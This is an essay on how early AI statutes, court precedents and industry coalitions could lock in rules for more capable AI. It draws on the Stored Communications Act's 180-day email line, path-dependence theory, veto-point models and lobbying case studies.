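# Whether early laws, court rulings and lobbying coalitions could fix the rules for advanced AI

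## What it would mean for early AI law to be frozen

Lawmakers, judges and lobbyists began to settle the rules for artificial intelligence in the mid-2020s, when most people knew the technology as a chatbot or a coding assistant. AI systems have improved greatly since then and are still improving, but the rules stay the same until someone with the power to change them does so. The question is whether the early rules, especially the American ones, could stay in place and govern AI far more capable than the people who wrote them had in mind.

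One well-known argument about AI safety depends on whether early rules can be changed later. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set it out in *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) to arrive in one sudden jump, so it was cautious and at first held back GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the sensible course is to release each system, learn how it fails and how people misuse it, give society time to adapt, and apply the lessons to the next one.

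Critics quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) objected to the release step because harmful capabilities could reach the real world before anyone had fully mitigated them. But the argument also depends on somebody correcting the rules after a failure. OpenAI can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, and it built in revision to keep the framework from "ossifying". It also wants society to set the broad bounds on how AI behaves, and a democracy sets such bounds largely through law, which no single body can rewrite at will. If the law is frozen, people can learn from a small failure and still be unable to act on the lesson before a larger one. Frozen rules would weaken the argument but not refute it, because companies might still fix their products voluntarily.

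### Where American law on a new technology comes from

A federal statute is made when the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. State legislatures pass their own statutes, but federal law displaces state law where the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. A statute stays in force until the legislature amends or repeals it, a court strikes it down, or it reaches an expiry date set in its text. Congress often leaves technical detail to agencies, which issue rules under the power a statute gives them. To make or undo a rule, an agency generally has to publish a proposal and take public comments.

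Executive orders are quicker to issue than statutes, but they are weaker and unlikely to freeze AI law. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated, and that a later president can generally revoke it. *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, from the Federation of American Scientists, relays the research service's point that a new president can cancel an order at once but cannot repeal a statute alone.

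Courts decide what all this law means in particular disputes, and some of their decisions, called precedents, control later disputes. The doctrine that courts should follow precedents is called *stare decisis*. Wayne, Painter and Mayer (2025), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, explain which courts must follow which. The 94 federal district courts, the lowest level, hold trials, and their decisions never bind another court. Twelve regional courts of appeals sit above them. Each binds only the district courts in its own region, so a judge in California can disagree with a ruling from the court that covers Ohio. The Supreme Court binds every court on questions of federal law. The higher courts can also reverse their own past decisions, though they look for a better reason than disagreement. State courts form separate systems with a similar hierarchy, and the rulings of federal district and appeals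 courts do not bind them.

Many lawsuits end before any appeal because the parties settle. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training its models on pirated copies of their books. The settlement set no legal precedent, although one of the authors' lawyers, quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025), said it "sets a precedent requiring AI companies to pay copyright owners". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), describes the deal as non-binding but expects its price of $3,000 per work to become a starting point in other negotiations. A district judge had ruled that June that the training was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But a district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and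 the deal closed the case before an appeals court could rule. Experts who spoke to The Independent regretted that the case would leave no binding decision on whether the training was lawful.

### What can settle early

"Settlement" can mean the resolution of a lawsuit or an arrangement that people plan around and no longer expect to change. The two are easy to confuse, but a lawsuit can end without producing such an arrangement.

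A statute settles when its text stays the same while the things it covers change. A line of rulings settles when court after court adopts the same reading, until lawyers advise their clients on the assumption that the next court will too. A coalition can also settle, when groups that gain from a rule, or expect to, organise to obtain or defend it. A coalition has no legal force, but it can determine whether a statute ever changes. Any of the three can come first. A coalition may form to win a rule that does not exist yet, and judges may settle on one reading of a statute that legislators left vague.

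Early choices of this kind can have effects out of proportion to their size. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects early governance decisions to shape the later course of AI through path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. A settled rule may still be a good one, so a definition of "frozen" must not imply that the rule is bad.

### Three tests, and one subsection that holds both answers

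A frozen rule is a rule that stays in force and governs new technology although many of those able to change it want it changed. In practice that comes to three tests:

- The rule is still in force.
- Attempts to change it have failed despite wide support.
- It now covers things its drafters did not consider.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 American law, sets different rules for government access to stored emails depending on their age. Under the U.S. Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government needs a warrant from a judge to make a provider hand over the contents of messages it has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, the government can instead use a subpoena, which in many cases no judge has to approve beforehand, or a court order that requires less proof than a warrant. If it uses either of these, it must notify the customer,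 although it can delay the notice.

The 180-day cutoff made some sense at the time. The House Judiciary Committee's *Email Privacy Act* (2016), a report on a bill to abolish the cutoff, explains that people could not store much email in 1986, so Congress treated a message older than six months as abandoned. The same law now covers private Facebook messages and documents in the cloud, which are meant to be kept for years.

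Congress has tried repeatedly to fix this. In April 2016 the committee approved the bill 28–0, and the full House passed it 419–0 (Fortune, 2016). It died in the Senate, where its own sponsors withdrew it because of proposed amendments. The House passed it again by voice vote in February 2017 (Hunton, *House of Representatives Passes Email Privacy Act*). In 2018 supporters tried to add it to the annual defense bill, backed by a letter from more than 50 groups and companies, including Google and Amazon (Fisher Phillips, *Email Privacy Act Headed For U.S. Senate Consideration*). That failed too. McCutcheon (2024) describes a decade of continuous reform efforts, none of which succeeded.

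The latest attempt, from mid-2026, has sponsors from both parties and endorsers as different as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails*, 2026). The Senate version went to committee on June 1, and the legislative tracker BillTrack50 showed no further step by late July. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) call the existing rules "frozen in time" and think they suit AI even less than they suit cloud storage. Both are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado later ran Google's dealings with law enforcement.

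A rule can stay frozen inside a statute that lawmakers often amend, because a bill needs agreement at every stage and opponents can stop it at any one of them (a veto point). Congress amended this section in ten different years between 1988 and 2018, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. In December 2016, eight months after the 419–0 vote, it added words about courts-martial to the subsection that contains the 180-day line but left the line unchanged.

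Many users now have more protection in practice than the statute gives them. In 2010 the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that investigators had violated the Constitution by obtaining 27,000 of a suspect's emails without a warrant. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the Justice Department soon began using warrants for email in all criminal cases and made that its policy in 2013. But the ruling binds only courts in that region, and the department can withdraw its policy. The policy also does not cover civil investigations or state and local agencies, which the statute governs too. The old text would matter again if the practice changed.

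The warrant rule for newer messages is just as old, sits in the same subsection, and also covers services that nobody had thought of in 1986. But no comparable campaign has tried to remove it, and reformers want to extend it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026) would delete the words about 180 days so that the warrant rule covers every stored message. Calling such an accepted rule frozen would make the word mean little more than "old".

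The weak point in the tests is "wide support". A 419–0 vote shows it clearly, but few disputes over AI law will be that one-sided. If half a legislature wants a rule tightened and the other half wants it loosened, nearly everyone wants change but no particular change has a majority. Such a rule still fits the definition, but the evidence is weaker because some of the apparent blockage is honest disagreement about what the new rule should be.

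### Revision lag and the speed of AI

Revision lag is the time between wide recognition that a rule fits badly and its effective change. If the House vote of April 2016 marks wide recognition for the 180-day line, the lag is more than ten and a half years and growing. Counting from the 2010 ruling instead adds about five years. The definition deliberately excludes the time before wide recognition, though a rule may fit badly for years before most people notice.

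Ten years is a long time to leave a known mistake in the law, but email changed little between 2016 and 2026, so the mistake is still about the same, and one court and one department have contained part of the damage. A ten-year delay would matter more for AI, which is changing much faster. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of hard questions from many academic fields, in January 2025, the best AI score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, during the same two-year Congress, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

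The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate held and lawmakers took two years to revise a law, an ability that only rich laboratories could afford when lawmakers recognised a problem would cost about 1/170 as much by the time they fixed it. Over ten years, the cost would fall by a factor of more than a hundred billion. That figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that lawmakers can have very little idea what a rule would be governing at the end of a ten-year lag.

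Rapid technical change harms some rules more than others. The warrant requirement held up through forty years of it because it did not depend on any particular fact about computers, whereas the 180-day line depended on the price of storage. The risk to a rule depends on how long it takes to revise compared with how long technology takes to overturn its assumptions. If revision takes much longer, the rule will apply for most of its time in force to conditions it was not written for.

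### Too lax, too strict, or missing

The 180-day line is frozen too lax because it requires too little of the government. An AI counterpart would be a light duty or liability shield that lawmakers thought adequate for a chatbot that answers questions, but that still applied once AI agents were running businesses or laboratories. People would be harmed, and no one would be legally accountable.

Early law could also lock in rules that are too strict. Suppose a legislature had shared OpenAI's early worry about GPT-2 and banned the release of any model able to write convincing prose. OpenAI later reversed its own decision to withhold the full model, but a statute might have stayed in force after the worry had passed and kept ordinary writing software off the market. A compute threshold, which is a legal trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model, could become too strict or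 too lax. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed number may impose duties meant for the largest companies on a university group. A dangerous model may also fall below the threshold as training methods get more efficient.

It is hard to say whether a rule that is too lax would last longer than one that is too strict. Accidents draw attention to a lax rule, while the public never sees the drugs or tools that a strict rule prevented. But companies under a strict rule know what it costs them and can pay lobbyists to oppose it.

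Sometimes the absence of a rule becomes the lasting arrangement. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 article from a Washington think tank, describes how this happened with ordinary software. Neither Congress nor the courts ever clearly defined when a software maker must pay for harm. Private contracts, out-of-court deals and the licence agreements that users accept before running a program filled much of the gap, but they did not deal with physical injury or negligence. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company.

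A gap like this does not meet the tests for a frozen rule, because no text is in force. It can still have much the same effect as a rule frozen in too lax a form, and it may be harder to change, because reformers have no provision to repeal and must build a majority for something new. Congress could also create such a gap deliberately by barring state AI laws without passing a federal standard in their place. The states would then have no power to fill it.

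## How statutes and court precedents become hard to change

The 180-day line for stored email has remained law despite a 419–0 vote against it, so a rule can evidently last without lawmakers' approval. Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have proposed several explanations for why early arrangements persist, and more than one can apply to the same rule.

### Increasing returns

Many markets partly correct themselves. When the price of oil jumps, people save fuel and companies drill new wells, which brings the price back down. Under increasing returns, each step in one direction instead makes the next step in that direction more attractive.

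In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Arthur (1983) imagined two technologies, A and B, competing for buyers who arrive one at a time in an unknown order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Those who prefer A get 10 units of benefit from A and 7.5 from B, and those who prefer B get the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value for later buyers. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer. But once A is three adopters ahead, even buyers who prefer B will choose A, because 7.5 plus the number of A's adopters exceeds 10 plus the number of B's. From then on everyone buys A, and B can never catch up. If B gets three ahead first, everyone buys B from then on.

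Before any buyers arrive, A and B are equally likely to win. If the first buyer is an A-lover, A's chance of winning rises to two in three, and if the second is too, it rises to five in six. The contest lasts nine buyers on average, so the five-hundredth buyer will almost certainly have no influence on the result. The subsidy needed to reverse the result also grows with every sale. Just after A has won, slightly more than half a unit would send the next B-lover back to B. Twenty buyers later, it would take more than 20.5 units.

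The better technology can lose this contest. Suppose all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adopter, while technology B is worth 8 at first but would gain 3 with each adopter. The first buyer chooses A because it is worth more at the time. That raises A to 11 and leaves B at 8, so each later buyer chooses A for the same reason. After ten buyers A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if they had all chosen it.

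These ideas were unwelcome in economics at the time. The 1983 paper went through 14 rewrites over the next six years, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it. Economists usually cite the journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), which concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a path that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily change.

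The political scientist Pierson (2000) applied the argument to laws and institutions in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. Arthur had traced increasing returns to high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations about what others will do. All of these can build up around a statute. A company pays once to organise a compliance department around a legal definition. Its lawyers learn how judges read that definition, its insurers and customers write it into contracts, and everyone plans on it still being there in five years. All of this makes the definition harder to replace, whether or not it is a good one. The legal scholar Bell argues similarly in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for changing a legal approach depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it.

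Pierson thinks early choices are harder to reverse in politics than in business. A bad statute doesn't face competition the way a bad product does, and when policy fails it is often hard to tell which rule was responsible. Politicians also face the drawbacks of a reform immediately, while the benefits often arrive under a successor. When an adviser urged Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, to fix Social Security's long-term finances in 1981, Stockman declined to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Lawmakers who expect their opponents to take power may also deliberately make their own rules hard to undo.

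But governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to change at once. In one of Arthur's examples, drivers on an island choose which side of the road to use. Once most keep left, paying individual drivers a little to keep right will achieve nothing useful. Sweden's government moved all the country's traffic from left to right on one day in September 1967, twelve years after voters had rejected the idea by a large majority. Pierson gives Britain's adoption of metric units as a similar case but warns against making too much of it, since the cost of switching was fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together.

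### Veto points and the 34th senator

A change to a statute must first pass the legislature. In *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, the political scientist Krehbiel (1996) showed that supermajority requirements alone can block change, even when the same party controls Congress and the presidency. In this account, the decisive vote on a bill belongs to the senator whose support ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one who completes a simple majority. Krehbiel's later book *Pivotal Politics* made the theory widely known.

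In a simple model, the 100 senators are numbered from most liberal (1) to most conservative (100). The president is on the left, the House goes along with the Senate, and each senator wants the rule as close as possible to their own position. A move to the right needs 67 votes, because the president will veto it and an override takes two-thirds. Counting from the right, the 67th vote is senator 34's. A move to the left has the president's support but needs 60 votes to end a filibuster, and the 60th vote from the left is senator 60's.

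| The rule matches the wishes of | Who wants to move it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Senator 30 | 70 senators, to the right | They override the veto and the rule moves |
| Senator 40 | 60 senators, to the right | The president vetoes, they are 7 votes short, and the rule stays |
| Senator 58 | 57 senators and the president, to the left | A filibuster holds, they are 3 votes short, and the rule stays |
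| Senator 65 | 64 senators and the president, to the left | They end the filibuster and the rule moves |

With senators numbered from left to right and a president on the left, any rule between senators 34 and 60 stays in place, even if a majority wants to move it. With a president on the right, the blocked zone runs from senator 41 to senator 67. A rule outside the zone can move only a limited distance. For example, if the president is on the left, the senators are evenly spaced and the rule is at senator 30, senator 34 will reject any move past 38 because the result would be worse for them than the old rule.

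In *Revolving Gridlock*, the political scientists Brady and Volden apply this theory to the minimum wage, which reached $3.35 an hour in 1981 and stayed there for the rest of the decade. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against an increase, seven short of the 60 needed.

The model leaves a lot out. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lectures, Magazinnik lists its main assumptions: there are no parties or interest groups, opinion runs along a single line, and the majority party does not control which proposals reach a vote. The model's central prediction, that Congress passes fewer major laws when the blocked zone is wide, did badly in early tests. In *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017), Gray and Jenkins found that the prediction held for laws that divide left and right, but that Congress passed *more*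 of the laws that don't when the zone was wide.

The 180-day rule also fits the theory poorly, because a rule that no representative voted to keep should have been easy to change. The bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it partly because of an unrelated amendment that would have expanded the FBI's power to obtain internet records without a judge's approval. A change with broad support may therefore still fail if lawmakers can attach a contested amendment to it.

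### How precedent hardens

Courts don't face filibusters, but the Supreme Court has given itself a reason to keep rulings it might now decide differently. Its clearest recent explanation came in a dispute over a Spider-Man toy. Stephen Kimble had patented a glove that shot foam string, and Marvel agreed to pay him royalties with no end date. Kimble asked the Court to overrule *Brulotte v. Thys Co.*, a 1964 decision that bars patent holders from charging royalties for the use of an invention after its patent expires.

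In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC*, the Court refused by six votes to three to overturn the old rule, and Kagan (2015), writing for the majority, told the rule's critics to seek relief from Congress. The majority conceded a "broad scholarly consensus" against it, as Golden (2015) points out in *Property and Contract at a Legal Acme*, and did not argue that the rule was good economics. It answered that respecting precedent "means sticking to some wrong decisions".

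According to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary of a case challenging its precedent *Brulotte*, overruling a precedent always takes a "special justification" beyond the belief that the earlier judges were wrong. The bar is higher when the precedent interprets a statute, because Congress can amend a statute by an ordinary vote. A misreading of the Constitution can otherwise be corrected only by an amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. The justices also counted it in *Brulotte*'s favour that Congress had passed up several chances to reverse it.

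This reasoning depends on Congress being able to act. Justice Alito, who dissented, doubted that it would, and The New York Times quoted his reason, "Passing legislation is no easy task." Krehbiel's model describes the problem more precisely. If a court reads a vague statute the way senator 40 prefers, sixty senators would like to change that reading and cannot, although Congress might never have enacted it. Judges who then take Congress's silence as approval are mistaken, because the vote was blocked. Courts and Congress can each leave the other to correct the reading for decades.

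Precedent also makes the order of cases matter. *Path Dependence in the Law*, a 2001 paper by the legal scholar Hathaway, distinguishes three versions of path dependence and applies them to the common law, which judges build up case by case. The first is increasing returns, described above. The second, from evolutionary biology, is a pattern of long stable periods broken by short bursts of change. The third, from rational choice theory, concerns the order in which decisions are made.

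A new machine injures a bystander, and three judges must decide whether the maker, the operator or the victim bears the cost. Judge 1 ranks the options maker, operator, victim. Judge 2 prefers operator, victim, maker, and Judge 3 prefers victim, maker, operator. If the first lawsuit sets the maker against the operator, the judges choose the maker by two votes to one. A later case between the maker and the victim then shifts the cost to the victim, again by two to one. If the first lawsuit instead sets the operator against the victim, the judges choose the operator, and a later case between the operator and the maker shifts the cost to the maker. The judges hold the same opinions in both sequences. If they could reopen old questions, they would keep changing the answer, because a majority prefers some alternative to each option. *Stare decisis* prevents them from reopening those questions,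 so the order of the lawsuits determines who pays.

An early case can also determine what later judges ask. Kimble wanted courts to examine whether a particular royalty deal harmed competition, which requires defining a market and studying the barriers to entry. Under *Brulotte*, a judge asks only whether the payment is for use after the patent expired. Companies learned to draft contracts around the rule, so fewer disputes arose that might have exposed its faults. Early rulings on Section 230 similarly set the question for later internet cases. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent may keep judges from noticing that conditions have changed, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify the old answer.

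### Drift and the problem of timing

The effect of a rule can change even when its text does not. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Jacob Hacker described this process, known as policy drift, in American social programmes. Conservatives seldom managed to abolish the programmes, but Congress did not update the rules as family life and employment changed, so people ended up less protected. Hacker argues that drift often has supporters, because politicians who would lose a vote on repeal can get part of what they want by blocking updates.

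The minimum wage shows how large the effect of drift can be. In 1988 Democrats in Congress calculated that the wage would have to rise from $3.35 to $4.50 an hour to make up for inflation since the start of the decade, which means it had lost about a quarter of its value. Conservatives who had lacked the votes to cut the wage had no reason to object. But drift also helped to break the deadlock, because inflation pushed the wage so low that even some of its opponents would accept an increase. In November 1989 President George H. W. Bush signed a rise to $4.25, five months after vetoing a larger one.

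Inflation lowered the real value of the minimum wage, which lawmakers disagreed about, by enough to change some votes. Technical change won't necessarily make AI law easier to revise in the same way, because it may create a group that profits from the outdated rule and will defend it.

Drift would matter less if lawmakers could wait to legislate until they understood a technology. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that early on, a society can easily steer a technology but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The same year, Langdon Winner compared inventions to founding laws in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* People have the widest choice when they first introduce a system, and afterwards their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit.

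Both were writing about technology, but legislation on a new technology has the same problem. A rule is easiest to pass before any business depends on its absence, which is also when lawmakers know least. The dilemma is a matter of degree, though, because late control can still work. Congress first required federal safety standards for cars in 1966, 58 years after the Model T. The standards worked, but the delay meant several decades of avoidable deaths. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

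### What breaks a rule loose

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), found that American policy goes through long quiet periods and then large, sudden changes, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists who share a view of the problem. Change comes when outsiders get the public to see the subject differently and take it to a new forum. In their main example, civilian nuclear power, a supportive agency and congressional committee ran policy with little opposition in the 1950s. By the 1970s, critics were fighting nuclear power before courts and state regulators, and the old arrangement collapsed.

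Disasters are the most familiar way for a neglected subject to get attention. Steamboats carried much of America's trade in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often exploded. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that year, but it was vague. District judges, who knew little about boilers, appointed the inspectors, and most people who understood boilers were disqualified from the job because they made money from them. The law also required "suitable" lifeboats without defining the word, so standards varied from place to place.

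These faults stayed in the law for 14 years. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay*, which carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, burned on the Hudson after racing a rival, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stricter law 33 days later, which required inspectors to pressure-test boilers and pilots and engineers to hold licences. But enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a poorly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with uniform standards until 1871.

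Disasters moved Congress to act three times, but it took 33 years to arrive at a system that worked. The 1852 vote was quick, but people had been dying under the weak law since 1838. Disasters also lead to reform only when everyone can see them and trace them to their cause. AI might cause a disaster like that, or its harms might be harder to see.

Disasters do even less to loosen a rule that is too strict, because most of the harm it does goes unseen. In 1865 Britain's Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead carrying a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but did not free light motor vehicles from the speed limits until 1896.

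Courts sometimes correct themselves, but this can be hard even when every judge agrees that the original decision was wrong. Rulings from 1967 and 1992 let a state make a seller collect sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there. The justices had mail-order catalogues in mind, but the rule later exempted many internet sales. The Supreme Court overruled it in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* in 2018, by five votes to four. All nine justices thought the 1967 decision had been wrong, but the four dissenters wanted to leave the remedy to Congress. The vote was this close even though the old rule rested on the Constitution and so lacked the extra protection that courts give to their readings of statutes.

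Congress can reverse the courts quickly when an election changes who holds the pivotal votes. In May 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter, a factory supervisor, had complained too late about unequal pay, because the deadline ran from the original pay decisions and not from each paycheck. The House passed a bill to undo the ruling that summer. In April 2008 it got 56 votes in the Senate, four short of ending a filibuster. The arguments had hardly changed after that, but the November election brought in new senators, and the Senate then passed the bill 61–36. It became law in January 2009, twenty months after the ruling.

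Reformers who can't repeal a rule may be able to get around it. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Kathleen Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck describe layering, in which lawmakers keep the old rule but add a new one that gradually replaces it in practice. In 2015 California required its own police to get a warrant for stored messages of any age in criminal investigations. The federal 180-day cutoff still exists, but it no longer determines what those officers can do. States can do this only where federal law lets them set stricter rules.

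### Locked in, or simply useful?

It is easy to attribute a lasting rule to path dependence in hindsight. Scholars can pick a rule that has survived and trace it to an accident near its beginning, but this leaves out rules that started by accident and soon disappeared. Even the textbook cases are in dispute. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a guide to the model, presents the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS video recorder as inferior products that won. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis deny that such outcomes are common in markets. They argue that an investor who sees that a neglected product is better can make money by backing it, and that an error nobody could have avoided at the time shouldn't count as inefficiency.

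Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one, so the market's remedy isn't available in law. That seems right, but it shows only that bad rules *could* last. Pierson also accepts that claims about whole political systems are hard to test, since they involve many variables and few cases, and that path dependence never makes an arrangement permanent. Change continues within limits until something weakens whatever kept the old arrangement in place.

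One way to tell a locked-in rule from one that lasts because it works is to look at what lawmakers choose when they start afresh. The federal warrant rule for newer emails is as old as the 180-day line, and changing either requires getting past the same veto points. When California wrote its own law, it kept the warrant rule but dropped the 180-day line, which is good evidence that only the warrant rule has survived on its merits.

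Failed attempts to repeal a rule can also help show whether it is blocked from changing. A rule that nobody tries to repeal is probably tolerable, though opponents may have given up because they expected to lose. Repeated majorities just short of 60 votes suggest a blockage, and if opponents then gain the missing votes and soon overturn the rule, as in the Ledbetter case, the blockage was real. If similar countries or states began with different rules by accident and later converged on one, that rule was probably better. If they kept different rules although people in both places preferred the same one, switching costs or veto points are the more likely explanation.

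The most convincing evidence of lock-in would be a successful prediction. AI statutes are new enough that researchers can record now what companies have spent to comply, who would have to agree to an amendment, and what event should make each rule easier to change. If a statute then changes easily while all the supposed obstacles remain, it was not locked in.

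## How interest coalitions form around a rule and defend it

A filibuster or a committee chair can block a change to a law, but someone has to want it blocked, often an organised group that profits from the existing law. Economists have a well-known explanation for why such groups organise while the people who pay for the law usually don't.

### Five firms and 200 million people

The economist Mancur Olson gave that explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to five firms and costs the public $2 billion. Each firm gains $200 million, while each of 200 million people loses $10. The country would be $1 billion a year better off without the rule.

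Suppose a $30 million lobbying campaign makes the rule 20 percentage points more likely to survive the year. That is worth $40 million to each firm, so any of the five would pay for the whole campaign alone. An equally effective campaign against the rule would be worth $2 to each member of the public and would cost each of them 15 cents. But no one person's 15 cents will decide the outcome, and people who don't contribute benefit just as much if the campaign succeeds, so most don't contribute and the campaign never starts.

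Large groups do organise when members get something that outsiders can't, such as insurance or professional training. Small groups have a milder version of the same problem, because every firm benefits no matter who pays. Olson expected the biggest members to pay most of the cost. The funding of Leading the Future, the largest campaign group backed by the AI industry, largely fits this pattern. It had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to *Leading the Future* (2026), a page in Transformer's tracker of campaign filings. All but about half a million dollars came from four people: the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna.

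Companies also seek new rules, because governments can do things for them that they cannot do themselves. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists now call regulatory capture. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. He also found that state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s were looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

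The theory does not predict whether an industry will want strict rules or lax ones. A company may want a strict rule that its rivals cannot afford to follow, or a lax rule that displaces a stricter one.

### Rules that create their own defenders

A captured rule is not necessarily permanent. The airlines lost their protection in 1978, when Congress let carriers choose their own routes and fares. The political scientist Eric Patashnik discusses this case in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of why some reforms last and others unravel after the public stops paying attention. Airline deregulation lasted because it soon divided the industry, which might otherwise have united to reverse it. Some carriers built networks around hub airports, low-fare newcomers took passengers from them, and several established airlines went bankrupt.

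The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lasted less well. It removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the groups that wanted tax breaks and the congressional committees that could grant them remained, and many breaks came back. A 1996 law meant to phase out farm subsidies fared even worse. Crop prices fell, Congress began paying emergency aid within two years, and in 2002 it put price-linked payments back into law.

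Political scientists call this process policy feedback. A rule changes what people have to lose, and so who will fight over it later. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell traced how Social Security helped turn older Americans from a fairly quiet group into the country's most active voters. Feedback can also lead to a law's repeal. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older people, and charged better-off retirees up to $800 a year for it. Many of them already had similar coverage from former employers. They were organised and furious, and Congress repealed the law within eighteen months.

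By this reasoning, the early AI rules most likely to last are those that give someone income or protection. A law requiring yearly outside audits would create an auditing industry, and the auditors would defend the law whether or not their audits found anything. Shielded companies, their investors and their insurers would defend a liability shield. A requirement to publish a safety document pays nobody much and costs the largest companies little, so it would probably attract no strong defenders or opponents.

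### Passengers as lobbyists

Some companies have overcome the difficulty Olson saw in organizing large groups. In a 2019 article on the platform business model, K. Sabeel Rahman and Kathleen Thelen argued that firms such as Uber draw political strength from an alliance with consumers. Patient investors cover years of losses, which keeps prices low while millions of people get used to the service. Whenever a regulator threatens the company, it can reach all of them through its app at almost no cost.

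In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the growth of Uber's fleet. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders long waits or no cars, and invited them to write to City Hall. The city dropped the plan within a week. In Austin, Texas, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million in 2016 on a referendum to replace the city's fingerprint checks for drivers with lighter rules. They lost by 56% to 44% and stopped operating there. A year later the state legislature overrode the city's rules, and the companies came back.

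California's rule on ride-hailing drivers comes closest to being deliberately fixed in place. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept their drivers as independent contractors. It passed with almost 59% of the vote. Its text lets the legislature amend it only by a seven-eighths majority in each house, and only in ways consistent with its purpose.

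New York and California still adopted new rules. New York's council froze new ride-hailing licences in 2018, when traffic was worse and many drivers were in financial distress. In 2025 California gave drivers the right to form unions without making them employees, in a deal that also cut the insurance the companies had to carry. Because the seven-eighths rule is still in force, California's reformers bargained with the companies and added a new law alongside the old one.

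AI companies also have many users, but those users have not so far mobilised politically on the companies' behalf. In November 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). One reason may be that most proposed AI laws would not take away products people already use. A cap on Uber's fleet immediately meant longer waits for riders, whereas a duty to test an unreleased model has no effect that current users would notice. A rule that made a popular chatbot worse or unavailable might lead its users to defend it as loyally as Uber's users defended Uber.

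### Who wants what from AI law

The groups now fighting over AI law each want to settle some questions and keep others open. Open-weight advocates, for instance, defend publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone can run or modify the model.

| Group | Wants to settle | Wants to keep open or reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors behind Leading the Future | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Any detailed duty to test or license models |
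| Open-weight advocates | The freedom to publish weights | Size thresholds, so that they can rise as computing gets cheaper |
| Rights holders | Consent and payment for training on their work | Early rulings that treated training as fair use |
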